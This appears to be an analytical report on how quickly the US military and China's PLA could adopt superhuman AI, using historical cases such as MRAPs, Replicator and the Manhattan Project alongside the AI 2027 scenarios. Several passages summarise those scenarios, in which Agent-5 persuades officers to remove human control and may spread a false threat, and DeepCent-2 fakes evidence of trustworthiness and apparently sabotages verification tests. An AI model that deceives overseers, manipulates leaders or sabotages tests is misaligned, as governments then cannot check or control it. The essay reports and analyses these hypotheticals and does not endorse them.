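The drone's shortcomings caused some of this delay, and a better drone might have succeeded within a few years. But infantry brigades had valued the same Shadow for watching the ground, so the Army's choice of where to put it also mattered. The last few years of the programme are the clearest evidence of organisational delay, because the Army carried on even though crews already knew that the pairing didn't work.

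Tanks took about as long. Britain first sent them into battle in September 1916. Germany formed its first panzer divisions, which combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers, 19 years later, in 1935. They helped defeat France in 1940, 24 years after the first tank attack. France had roughly as many tanks as Germany, some with thicker armour, but had spread many of them among its infantry. The 24 years include technical progress as well as learning, since Germany's tanks of 1940 were faster than the first British ones and had radios. For most of that time, there was also no large war to make armies change faster.

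### Training people and units

Operators of the US Army's larger drones need at least a year of schooling before they fly real missions. For small drones, the Army has a three-week course that it runs six times a year, and the Marine Corps has courses of two to fifteen days. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a pilot of a small attack drone needs about three months to become minimally effective, so graduates of these short courses may still have most of their learning ahead of them.

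Training individuals is also only part of the work. The Pentagon's framework for changing how it fights covers eight areas: doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and policy. Even a perfect weapon addresses only materiel. Replicator, the Pentagon's earlier push for cheap drones, came with no new doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them.

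Uncertainty of this kind can stop a unit from using software it already has. A defence official told Steckler that the captain of a warship fighting Houthi forces from Yemen in 2024 put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about relying on it in combat. The update might have been quick to install, but the captain had no doctrine or training to guide the decision.

### Testing as a separate delay

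A laboratory can finish a system and Congress can fund it before anyone knows whether it works against an enemy. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter for surveillance and targeting, in 2012 after an urgent request. It flew a year later, but development and assessment continued until it became operational in 2019. In 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

The THAAD missile defence system took longer, with testing starting in 1995 and the first system reaching the field in 2008. After years of failed tests, the manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. A superhuman designer could probably have avoided many of them, so 13 years is too long an estimate of the testing time for a weapon it designed.

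Cheap systems need much less testing. Ukraine can approve a new drone in as little as two weeks, partly because a unit that receives a bad one simply stops using it. The undersea drones and nuclear interceptors in *AI 2027* can't be discarded that easily.

The Pentagon could also test faster without superhuman AI. In December 2025 GAO found that the policies for the Pentagon's most expensive kinds of weapon programme largely left out good commercial practices, such as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and using digital twins (detailed computer models of a product).

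### The cuts of May 2025

Instead, the Pentagon shrank the office that oversees testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025. The armed services run most tests themselves, and DOT&E monitors whether the tests are adequate and reports to Congress. Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

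The order left 30 civilian posts, but reports differ on how many there were before. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126, of which 106 were filled, while the posts in the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. By January 2026 the total had risen to 45. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, though some of those it dropped had ended or merged.

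Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, sometimes in kinds of warfare they knew little about. When work on a support contract stopped, they had trouble getting test data for about two months. They worried that the services might use middle-tier acquisition, the faster route for prototypes and proven designs, to avoid some tests. Only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's list in February 2026, according to a critical letter from members of Congress released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

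In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former officials said the cuts might get weapons to units sooner, at the risk of losing independent oversight. Some thought safety might not suffer, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). The services still run the tests, so the cuts alone don't shorten testing much, but they make it easier for a service to skip a difficult test or field a weapon despite a bad result.

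This is some evidence for the scenarios, since it shows a government accepting weaker scrutiny for the sake of speed even in peacetime. But weaker scrutiny may not shorten the adoption lag. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that soldiers bypass systems they don't trust, so a faulty system could reach units early and then sit unused.

Too much trust is dangerous as well. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries operating in a largely automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot had undergone decades of testing. A general-purpose AI model is harder to test because it does many different tasks and its maker replaces it every few months. Kane and Chaudhry think no office in the Pentagon can independently evaluate such models on the scale required.

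In a 2024 evaluation, the Pentagon's Maven system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. It has probably improved since, but the Pentagon has released no later figures.

### If the AI does the learning

The strongest objection to everything above is that it measures how fast people learn. A superhuman AI could read every manual, after-action report and maintenance log in a day. It could fight thousands of simulated campaigns and write new doctrine from the results. An army has to train each new lieutenant separately and loses what they know when they leave, but the AI could copy itself to every headquarters and give the whole force equally well-trained staff officers by the end of the week.

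Aschenbrenner makes a commercial version of this argument in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compares GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read any company documents. The employee is of little use on the first day but quite useful after a month. He expects later models to be onboarded in a similar way and then work as "drop-in remote workers", who join meetings, use ordinary software and spend weeks on a project alone.

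Models between GPT-4 and the drop-in worker will take a great deal of tedious work to integrate, because companies have to change their routines and build software around them. The drop-in worker will take far less. Aschenbrenner thinks it may well arrive before companies have finished integrating the earlier models, in which case AI's economic value would jump.

If he is right, Maven and GenAI.mil are poor guides to how fast an armed force could adopt superintelligence, because people have to learn to use those tools, whereas a superintelligence would be more like a colleague. The scenarios could then be right to show years of slow adoption followed by a few very fast months.

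But Aschenbrenner is discussing jobs that people can do remotely. Dropping an AI into an existing job is also quick because nothing else has to change, and that limits the benefit. A corps would have better staff officers, which could be very valuable, but it would be like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and kept the same layout. The change in the military balance that the scenarios describe would probably require the equivalent of rebuilding the factory.

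### Which tasks could AI take over?

Writing doctrine is the easiest task to speed up, because an AI could draft a manual in minutes and revise it after every exercise. But drafting is often a small part of the delay. The Army took 12 years, from 2013 to 2025, to replace its fitness test. Research took only the first four years, so an AI that designed the ideal test immediately would have saved a third of the time. Trials, logistical problems, a false start and the involvement of Congress took the other eight.

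Simulation can replace a lot of practice, especially for headquarters staff, who already work at screens. But a simulator contains only what its makers know about the enemy. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, according to Steckler. A superhuman AI would think of many more tricks than a human designer, but it could also help the enemy invent new ones.

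AI could speed up instruction even more. The Army's small-drone course runs six times a year, while an AI tutor could teach in every unit every day and adapt to each soldier. If AI flew the drone, the force wouldn't need a trained pilot. The objection is strongest here, and a scenario that assumed a year of operator training for a fully autonomous drone would be too cautious. Mechanics and the soldiers who fight beside the drones would still need training.

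Live exercises are harder to shorten. The Army needed ten months of exercises to choose a data layer for NGC2. A better AI might have needed fewer exercises to reach the same decision, but each one would still have taken days or weeks and required vehicles, fuel and land. Most American training areas can't yet support units that want to routinely fly and crash drones. A commander could skip the exercises and let the AI learn in combat, but mistakes there would kill people on the commander's own side.

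Units also have to trust each other. Drones, crewed aircraft and artillery shells share the same airspace, and in Ukraine friendly fire and radio interference between friendly units are common. Copies of one AI in every headquarters could coordinate far better than human staffs, without needing time to build working relationships. But a helicopter crew that has to fly through a drone swarm controlled by the AI would still want to see the swarm work beforehand.

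Legal responsibility for a strike depends very little on how clever the AI is. An AI could assemble the evidence in seconds, but a person still has to take responsibility for approving the strike. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Sensors and radios had improved in between, so the longer wait must be due to the rules and the circumstances. If leaders were willing to change the rules, they could shorten this delay faster than any other.

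Career incentives might get worse. The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) cited a RAND study that found people resisted AI partly because they feared losing their value to the organisation. Staff officers would have much more reason to fear this if AI could do their whole job. The Army has also struggled to reward people who learn about AI, and officers in its AI Scholar programme have had worse promotion results than the Army at large. A defence secretary can rewrite the promotion rules in a month, but the officers who benefit will take years to reach senior ranks. AI might help, though, by making failure harder to hide. An AI reading deployment records in the 2010s would have detected the Shadows that units left behind.

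### What AI agents have shown so far

The AI agents that the Pentagon used in 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence about superhuman AI, because most are still tools that need engineers and supervisors. The reported fivefold rise in Maven's targeting after it added Claude supports Aschenbrenner's view, since users already had the platform and seem to have needed little reorganisation. The 101st Airborne's cyber agent is evidence against his view, because engineers first had to move in with the soldiers to build it.

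Army Cyber Command treats its AI agents almost exactly as Aschenbrenner imagines, starting them on basic tasks like new recruits. An agent may master those tasks in an afternoon, but it gets harder ones only once its supervisors are satisfied. With a superhuman AI, most of the time spent teaching staff to use the system would instead go to evaluating how well it performs, and the Pentagon is short of people who do that work.

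Orders from senior leaders have not been enough either. The Pentagon set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. They attributed the wider problem to shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and testing capacity, and to slow security approvals. A human engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance before starting useful work, but an AI engineer already running on a secret network would avoid that wait.

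## How much faster do armed forces adopt in a crisis?

In a crisis, armed forces can buy and build much faster than usual, but they can still take years to decide what to buy, and learning to use what they buy is harder to speed up. Marines in Iraq asked for blast-resistant trucks more than two years before the Pentagon made them its top priority in May 2007. About a year after that decision, the Pentagon had over 9,000 of them.

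The scenarios assume that armed forces will adopt AI at emergency speed, so the table compares five efforts to adopt something quickly. "Decision" is the date when leaders committed to a large effort.

| Effort | Need | Decision | First use | Use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (atomic bomb) | August 1939: Einstein's letter | December 1941 | August 1945 | Late 1940s: dozens of bombs |
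| MRAP armoured trucks | February 2005: request from Iraq | May 2007 | A few from 2003; first units ready October 2007 | May 2008: 9,121 delivered |
| Ukraine's small drones | February 2022: Russian invasion | From July 2022, in several steps | 2022 | By 2025: nearly five million made in a year |
| Replicator drones | August 2023 | August 2023 | First deliveries in 2024 | Missed: only hundreds by August 2025 |
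| Pentagon effort against homemade bombs | June 2003 | September 2003 | Many tools, at different dates | Over $3 billion a year, but deaths rose |

### The Manhattan Project

Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about atomic bombs in August 1939, but Roosevelt didn't hear the letter's main points until October. Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project* that he was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, then changed his mind over breakfast the next day. Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, 28 months after the letter.

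The atomic bomb project sped up once it had an organisation of its own. Roosevelt approved an Army takeover in June 1942, according to the encyclopedia entry *S 1 Executive Committee*. On 17 September the Army appointed Leslie Groves, an engineer who had supervised the construction of the Pentagon, to lead the project. Within two days he had acted to obtain a site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority rating for materials, according to the Nuclear Museum. The project also got its own Military Policy Committee after a conference that month. The committee's chairman, Vannevar Bush, wrote directly to the Army's chief of staff in *Present Status and Future Program*.

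According to *General Priorities Program*, part of the project's official history, the project's overall priority rating stayed level with that of other war construction to avoid attracting attention. To compensate, officials could give individual orders the top rating, AAA, when they could justify it. James Conant, a scientific adviser to the project, told the writer Stephane Groueff in 1965 that getting the AAA rating had been one of the turning points.

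The atomic bomb required very little from the existing forces. In December 1944 the Army Air Forces set up the 509th Composite Group, which trained with fifteen modified B-29 bombers (Hill Air Force Base, *B-29 BW*). Only one of its squadrons existed beforehand (Whiteman Air Force Base, *Team Whiteman remembers 74th anniversary of atomic bombing*). The group moved to the Pacific island of Tinian between April and June 1945 and flew practice missions in June and July (Army Air Corps Museum).

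Scientists tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. The lag from a working weapon to first use was only three weeks because the bomber crews had started training seven months before anyone knew that the bomb worked. They also needed little new doctrine, since American bombers were already attacking Japanese cities. Producing the explosive material remained slow despite the project's priority, so the United States had very few bombs for several years. Maintenance and enemy countermeasures hardly had time to matter, because Japan surrendered within days.

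### Why the request for armoured trucks waited

Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs) are heavy armoured trucks, typically with a V-shaped hull that protects the crew from explosions underneath. By the end of 2003, homemade bombs were causing roughly half of American combat deaths in Iraq. On 17 February 2005 a Marine general there signed an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs.

The MRAP request seems to have stalled without anyone formally rejecting it. In June 2005 the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with a better-armoured version that was already in production. The office handling the request stopped work on it in August. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) found that the office never prepared a proposal for the council that could have approved a purchase. The former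 head of the Marine Corps told the auditors that he hadn't meant to stop the request. An information technology specialist closed the file in November 2006.

An internal Marine study, reported by The Honolulu Advertiser, attributed the delay to cost. MRAPs could cost up to $1 million each, and officials saw them as a threat to the budgets for lighter vehicles that were still years away. Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons (2009), in *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform*, instead blame the way the military decides what its forces need, and say leaders preferred to wait for a future vehicle with better mobility as well as protection. Both explanations are plausible, and waiting was easier because the armoured Humvee seemed good enough.

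Humvees have flat bottoms, so they were no longer good enough when insurgents made more use of bombs under the road in the summer of 2006. Commanders had sent new requests for MRAPs in May and July, which led to the first contract in November. In March 2007, generals were still telling Congress that MRAPs were an "unfunded requirement". Two months later Robert Gates, the new defense secretary, made them the Pentagon's top priority.

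### What top priority changed

Gates gave the MRAP a DX rating, the top rating, which the fictional OpenBrain contract also has in *AI 2027*. *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan 2009), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that the Pentagon also waived a restriction on where the armour steel could come from and paid to expand steel and tyre production. It awarded contracts to nine companies, and some suppliers bought steel before they had any orders. Congress provided most of the $22.7 billion through supplemental bills, outside the usual budget cycle. Factories built ten vehicles in February 2007 and had made 6,935 by March 2008.

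The Pentagon also fielded MRAPs while it was still testing them. It ran quicker tests of whether each design protected its crew, then ordered thousands of the vehicles before operational tests began.

All of this depended on a truck that companies already knew how to build. The Marines had used a few similar vehicles since 2004, and nine potential suppliers had come forward that winter, before the general signed his request. Sullivan considers the use of existing technology the biggest difference between the MRAP and ordinary programmes.

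The first units were ready 11 months after the first contract, about twelve times as fast as the 132-month average for major weapons. They were ready about 33 months after the general's request, which is only four times as fast as the average. The average also includes programmes that had to invent much of what they built, so urgency alone accounts for less than even the fourfold difference.

Maintenance and learning took longer. Each company's vehicles needed different parts and procedures, so the Pentagon set up a centre to train mechanics on several types. In October 2009 the armed services were only starting to decide how MRAPs fitted into their organisations. The Marines had cut their order from 3,700 to 2,300 because the vehicles were too heavy for the way they fight, according to Government Executive's *Behind the Wheel* (2008).

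Many of the older MRAPs then sat unused in Afghanistan, where they were too heavy for some roads. The Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (2011) reports that after the Pentagon bought a lighter version, insurgents planted larger bombs, and the Pentagon added armour that might make the vehicle less mobile again.

The MRAP was still a success on its main measure, the casualty rate. Defence officials reported a rate of 6% for MRAPs and 22% for armoured Humvees, though the two vehicles may have done different jobs. Some experts think the programme office's estimate that MRAPs saved up to 40,000 lives is too high.

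### Ukraine's drones

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the urgency was obvious to Ukraine's government. That July, it launched a campaign to buy drones, called the Army of Drones. Most of the drones it has bought since are simple ones that a pilot steers through a camera, and factories can make them from existing parts.

Russia's countermeasures came quickly too. Jamming can cut the radio link between drone and pilot, so Ukrainian units started flying some drones on fibre-optic cables. Both armies use decoys and smokescreens to mislead enemy surveillance. Steckler describes how Ukrainian companies have also added software that keeps a drone flying towards its target after it loses the pilot's signal. One company sells a guidance module for about $300. A March 2025 study from the think tank CSIS found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their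 target from 10–20% to about 70–80%, though the strikes were still not very precise.

Cheap software produced that large improvement, which supports the scenarios' claim that AI can spread quickly through existing weapons. Progress towards full autonomy has been slower. The drones still need pilots, and in January 2026, almost four years into the war, the head of a Ukrainian drone company called the state of swarming "overstated". Organisational change also took time, and Ukraine only decided to create a separate drone branch in 2024.

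Several American drones struggled in Ukraine at first despite the larger budgets behind them, and the companies that did better had tested and changed their products on the battlefield. AI-designed drones built in peacetime would presumably need some of the same corrections, even if the AI made fewer design mistakes.

### Replicator

Replicator was a Pentagon effort to field drones quickly without a war. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set a goal of fielding thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and Department of Defense (2024) gives the deadline as August 2025. The first deliveries came in 2024, according to Defense Daily's *First Replicator Unmanned Systems Delivered 'Earlier This Month,' Hicks Says*.

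The exact number Replicator delivered is classified (The Washington Times, 2025), but the best public estimate is "hundreds". Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reports that T.S. Allen, the project's former director, gave that figure for the period until he left, a few months before the deadline. Current and former defence officials told DefenseScoop (2025) much the same. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Congressional Research Service also found hundreds rather than thousands. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, Replicator delivered less than half of its goal on time.

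Officials had put thousands more drones on contract, according to MeriTalk, so the effort did speed up buying. Its supporters argue that changing how the Pentagon buys technology was the more important aim. But technical problems and the lack of doctrine persisted after the deadline. Hicks could give the project attention and push contracts through, but she had no front line where soldiers would find the faults within days.

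### Crash programmes that fell short

People who argue that governments can move fast in an emergency tend to cite the Manhattan Project and the MRAP, which biases the sample towards successes. In Gosling's history, France, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan also worked on fission or the bomb during the war, but none had a weapon by 1945. Germany's government failed to form a coherent strategy, and Japan couldn't keep the work a high priority as shortages grew. Britain couldn't spare the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival. An existential war gave these countries a motive for a crash programme, but it also used up the resources they needed for one.

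The Pentagon's own effort against homemade bombs is a closer comparison with the MRAP. In June 2003 General John Abizaid, the US commander for the region, called the bombs his top threat. That September the Army set up a small unit, which grew into the Joint IED Defeat Organization, with hundreds of staff and a budget of over $3 billion a year.

It had some success. According to Lamb and colleagues, the bombs' effectiveness, measured by the casualties they caused, fell from over 50% early in the war to under 10% by autumn 2007. But insurgents planted so many more bombs that American deaths rose anyway.

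The organisation had money, priority and an agreed threat. It concentrated on jamming bombs and finding the people who made them, and it had no authority to buy better armoured trucks. Some other tools still had to be developed. The Marines' new surveillance system, for example, didn't reach Iraq until February 2007. More people might have died without these efforts, but they show that a government can spend heavily on an emergency for years without solving it.

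### Would superhuman AI get emergency treatment?

MRAPs arrived quickly once leaders recognised the need, companies had a known product and the defense secretary was willing to override the normal process. The Manhattan Project began without a known product and, despite enormous resources, took 44 months from the decision to the bomb's first use.

A finished AI model would be a known product in the sense that the laboratory could copy it immediately. Proving that the model worked would be harder than proving that an MRAP did, because testers can't check a campaign plan as simply as they can set off a bomb under a vehicle. Any new weapons it designed would start out less proven than the MRAP was in 2007, although good simulations might narrow the gap.

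If the capability were secret, a small force could probably still adopt it fast. The crews of fifteen bombers trained for the atomic bomb in secret, and a team of military hackers could do the same with a new AI. But an army can't secretly teach a new way of planning to tens of thousands of staff officers. Secrecy would also remove the public pressure that helped troops in Iraq, because soldiers can't complain about lacking an AI they don't know exists. In December 2004 a soldier complained to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld at a public meeting about having to improvise armour, and within a week Rumsfeld had made armoured Humvees and armour kits a priority.

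Officials might agree that China is dangerous but disagree about whether they need better models than the ones they have. That dispute could delay adoption, much as the MRAP request waited for over two years even though the Pentagon could count the casualties. A total war would remove much of this resistance, as Steckler argues, but in *AI 2027* the United States and China never start one.

However, leaders can also act on an exaggerated threat. Einstein believed that Germany was supporting atomic research, and the Allies feared a German bomb until 1944. Yet Germany was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 might therefore be able to start an emergency programme by making a frightening claim about Chinese weapons, even if the claim was false.

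In the race ending, the new weapons exist in large numbers 7 to 15 months after senior officers agree in mid-2028 to speed up deployment. There is a precedent for production at that pace, since thousands of MRAPs arrived within about 12 months of Gates's decision, but the MRAP was a truck that several companies already knew how to make.

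## How fast could the PLA adopt superhuman AI, and what do the scenarios assume?

The scenarios assume, with little explanation, that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, adopts superhuman AI about as fast as the US military does. Public evidence suggests that the PLA can order AI software quickly and that China could probably build drones faster than the United States. There is very little evidence on how fast the PLA changes the way it fights, and most of its known weaknesses would hinder that change.

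### Equal speed by assumption

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 persuades American officers in mid-2028 to take humans out of the loop. The scenario covers the Chinese side in one sentence, in which the AIs in Beijing are making "the same argument". It doesn't show PLA officers hesitating or agreeing, but the two countries then build up their forces in parallel.

The PLA adopts superhuman AI slightly faster than the US military, counting from when each country develops it. Agent-5, the American model, is superintelligent in December 2027. DeepCent, the Chinese company, is three months behind in November, and its model is only mildly superhuman in early 2028. If the PLA accepts its AI's argument in mid-2028, as the parallel build-up implies, it takes perhaps three to five months to adopt it, compared with about six for the US military.

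Up to that point, *AI 2027* describes China's disadvantages in some detail. In August 2027, China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. DeepCent's research moves at half the pace of OpenBrain's. China's only advantage is centralisation, since one company uses almost all of its computing power. This helps its research, but the story gives no comparable detail about the PLA's networks, training or commanders.

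The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* partly explains China's adoption of military AI. DeepCent's model argues for a build-up in February 2028, and by June Chinese AI is part of the military and advises the government. Party leaders didn't fully trust it at first, but it has had time to prove its worth and has produced a great deal of convincing but false evidence that it is trustworthy. When American diplomats suggest tests, China has older models run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The diplomats suspect that it sabotaged the tests, because it may be in charge of security at the datacentres where they ran.

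*The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, is about whether China can build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks it can, by stealing American algorithms and building more power stations and datacentres than the United States. China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has. He thinks China might also get through the last stage of AI development faster by being less cautious. He concedes that the Chinese government could be incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, but he wouldn't count on either.

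Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, but it doesn't discuss how the PLA would adopt the resulting technology. A lead in AI becomes an equal lead in weapons only if both armed forces take equally long to adopt it.

### What the PLA plans to do

Chinese leaders describe military modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation brings in modern machinery, informatisation adds networks and data, and "intelligentisation" adds AI. The PLA is now working on the last two together, according to *China's Military AI Wish List*, a 2026 study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on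 China's Military*, says China expects the next revolution in warfare when armed forces "fully integrate" AI and related technologies. By that standard, a headquarters that only had access to a chatbot would be at a very early stage of adoption.

The PLA already has doctrine that AI could serve. According to the Pentagon, the PLA's main theory of war is system destruction warfare, which aims to paralyse an enemy by hitting its networks, sensors and command posts. A related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, uses AI to find the weak points to hit. Having this doctrine gives the PLA a head start over an armed force that buys drones before working out how to use them, as the Pentagon did with Replicator, but it doesn't show that an ordinary PLA brigade can fight this way.

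Training may be changing as well. Steckler mentions reports that China is teaching soldiers "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting flaws in its algorithms.

Two of China's three official target dates for its military are much later than the dates in the scenarios. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) reports that in October 2020 Xi Jinping announced a goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary. Two older goals are to basically complete military modernisation by 2035 and to have a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. Chinese planners presumably set these goals without expecting superintelligence to help. The PLA turns 100 in August 2027, four months before superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*, but the other two dates come years after the military build-up in that scenario.

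In April 2024, the PLA also broke up the Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and electronic operations since the end of 2015. A new Information Support Force took over the networks that connect the rest of the military. It answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA.

In principle, this addresses a problem that has slowed CJADC2, the American effort to connect sensors and weapons. No single office in that effort can make the services share data. But the Strategic Support Force was also meant to bring scattered functions together, and China's leaders disbanded it after about eight years. There is no public measure of whether its replacement works better.

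### What procurement documents can show

Most of the public evidence on the PLA's speed comes from its requests for bids. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 unclassified, AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They searched with keywords and a language model, then read a large share of the documents themselves. One PLA request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another was for software to predict how certain kinds of events would develop.

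Many of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none is for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is running a lot of small experiments to find out quickly what works.

Those deadlines cover only the time from signing the contract to the end of the project. The full adoption lag also includes the time to choose a supplier and everything that happens after delivery. The Pentagon can be just as fast over the contract period. Anduril says it had a prototype of the Army's NGC2 network ready in eight weeks, but equipping the divisions will take until about 2032.

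Contract award records are consistent with widespread experiments but give little sign that successful ones lead to larger orders. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. They name 1,560 winning organisations, of which only 338 (22%) won more than one contract. Two years may be too short for larger orders to appear, and some follow-up contracts are probably secret.

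State-owned companies and research institutes with military ties still take eleven of the first fifteen places on the list. Many requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, puts more emphasis on the private companies winning military AI work. It also describes the PLA's one-year ban on one of them, an IT company with 266 employees, for submitting falsified bidding documents, and calls such violations "common enough".

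The PLA moved quickly to use DeepSeek's models after the company released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that by March, a unit in Anhui Province was seeking a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". The PLA also requested a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. These few early requests came much faster than the Pentagon's department-wide chatbot, which took three years to arrive, but the two aren't directly comparable because the chatbot was a finished service.

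The number of such orders is uncertain. A 2025 Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld counted a dozen PLA tenders that year naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen, a rival Alibaba model. That October, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of documents in six months. Neither count shows how many people use the software, since one contract could serve anywhere from ten to ten thousand analysts.

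Chinese companies make the access stage easier by publishing their models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, finds that most Chinese laboratories release their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. A PLA unit can therefore run a model on its own machines without negotiating terms of use. The Pentagon lost access to Claude over such terms. But no government in an arms race would let a company publish a superintelligence, so the PLA would need the laboratory's help to use one, though the Party could order the laboratory to provide it.

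Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they have no information on how well the systems perform and can't tell how successfully the PLA is adopting them. Other researchers can't easily check the work because the requests are no longer online.

Any comparison with the United States is also biased. American auditors, journalists and members of Congress publish the Pentagon's failures, which is how outsiders know that antennas overheated in the Mojave and that Army aviators left their drones behind. China has no public equivalent of GAO's reports. Comparing Chinese purchase requests with American audits will therefore make the PLA look fast even if it has the same problems.

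### Drones on parade

The same bias affects the evidence on weapons. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a military parade in September 2025 where China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly with crewed jets. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* reports that China showed several models of these aircraft. The first equivalent American prototype had flown only the month before the parade.

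Neither a parade nor a televised demonstration can show whether an aircraft's software works or whether any squadron has trained with it. According to *Opposing Data Centers*, a partisan blog, Chinese state television showed a system called Atlas in March 2026, in which a single command vehicle can control up to 96 drones. If this is accurate, China has a working demonstration of a swarm but may be years from having units that can use one while an enemy jams their radios.

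### The case that the PLA would be faster

Manufacturing is China's clearest advantage. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that the United States has fallen far behind in drones, robots and other industries with large commercial markets, while its armed forces still depend on expensive crewed ships and aircraft. Steckler adds that the United States would need alternatives to Chinese parts to mass-produce autonomous drones, and that these don't yet exist.

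This matters a lot for the race ending of *AI 2027*. Until superintelligence arrives, computing power determines who is ahead, and China has little of it. Afterwards both countries need factories, robots and electricity, and China has plenty of these. Agent-5's better designs might make up for the difference, but the two arsenals seem to grow at the same pace, which is odd.

Central direction might also speed up the PLA's adoption of AI. In CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that subsidies and tax incentives encourage Chinese technology companies to adapt civilian products for military use. American buying, by contrast, has long "moved at a glacial pace", according to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. The PLA is also counting on many small improvements rather than waiting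 for a breakthrough. An armed force with years of practice on weaker models would have less to learn when a much better model arrived.

China's leaders may also want the technology more than American leaders do. The PLA sees AI that advises commanders as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, whose decisions its leaders don't trust. Those leaders might be glad to replace some of their officers' judgement, whereas experienced officers in the United States have to be persuaded to rely less on their own.

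### The case that the PLA would be slower

The same distrust could make AI harder to use well. Until an AI is reliable enough to run operations alone, officers have to notice when it is wrong and say so. That is difficult when officers have reason to fear leaders who distrust them. A summary of the Pentagon's latest report, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025), lists "widespread removals" of generals and admirals, some of which China hadn't made public. In October 2025, the Party expelled nine senior officers, including one of the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission.

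Purges could slow adoption by removing the people who sponsor new programmes and making their successors afraid of visible failure. They could also speed it up, because officers who owe their promotion to Xi are less likely to resist an order to use AI. These officers would probably obey quickly and report success whether or not the system worked.

The PLA hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. American forces have used Maven in real operations, while the PLA has to rely on exercises and simulations. It has sometimes taken a long time to master complicated new equipment, as its navy did with aircraft carriers.

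Chinese experts themselves describe technological obstacles to using AI in warfare, according to an earlier CSET review of dozens of Chinese journal articles on the subject. Probasco and colleagues add that China's big defence companies have historically struggled to develop the technology for intelligentisation, which is partly why the PLA now looks to commercial suppliers.

A shortage of chips would slow the PLA's use of AI as well as China's research. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory tried to buy sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They can't say how many of the chips the PLA obtained, and many of its other requests require Chinese technology.

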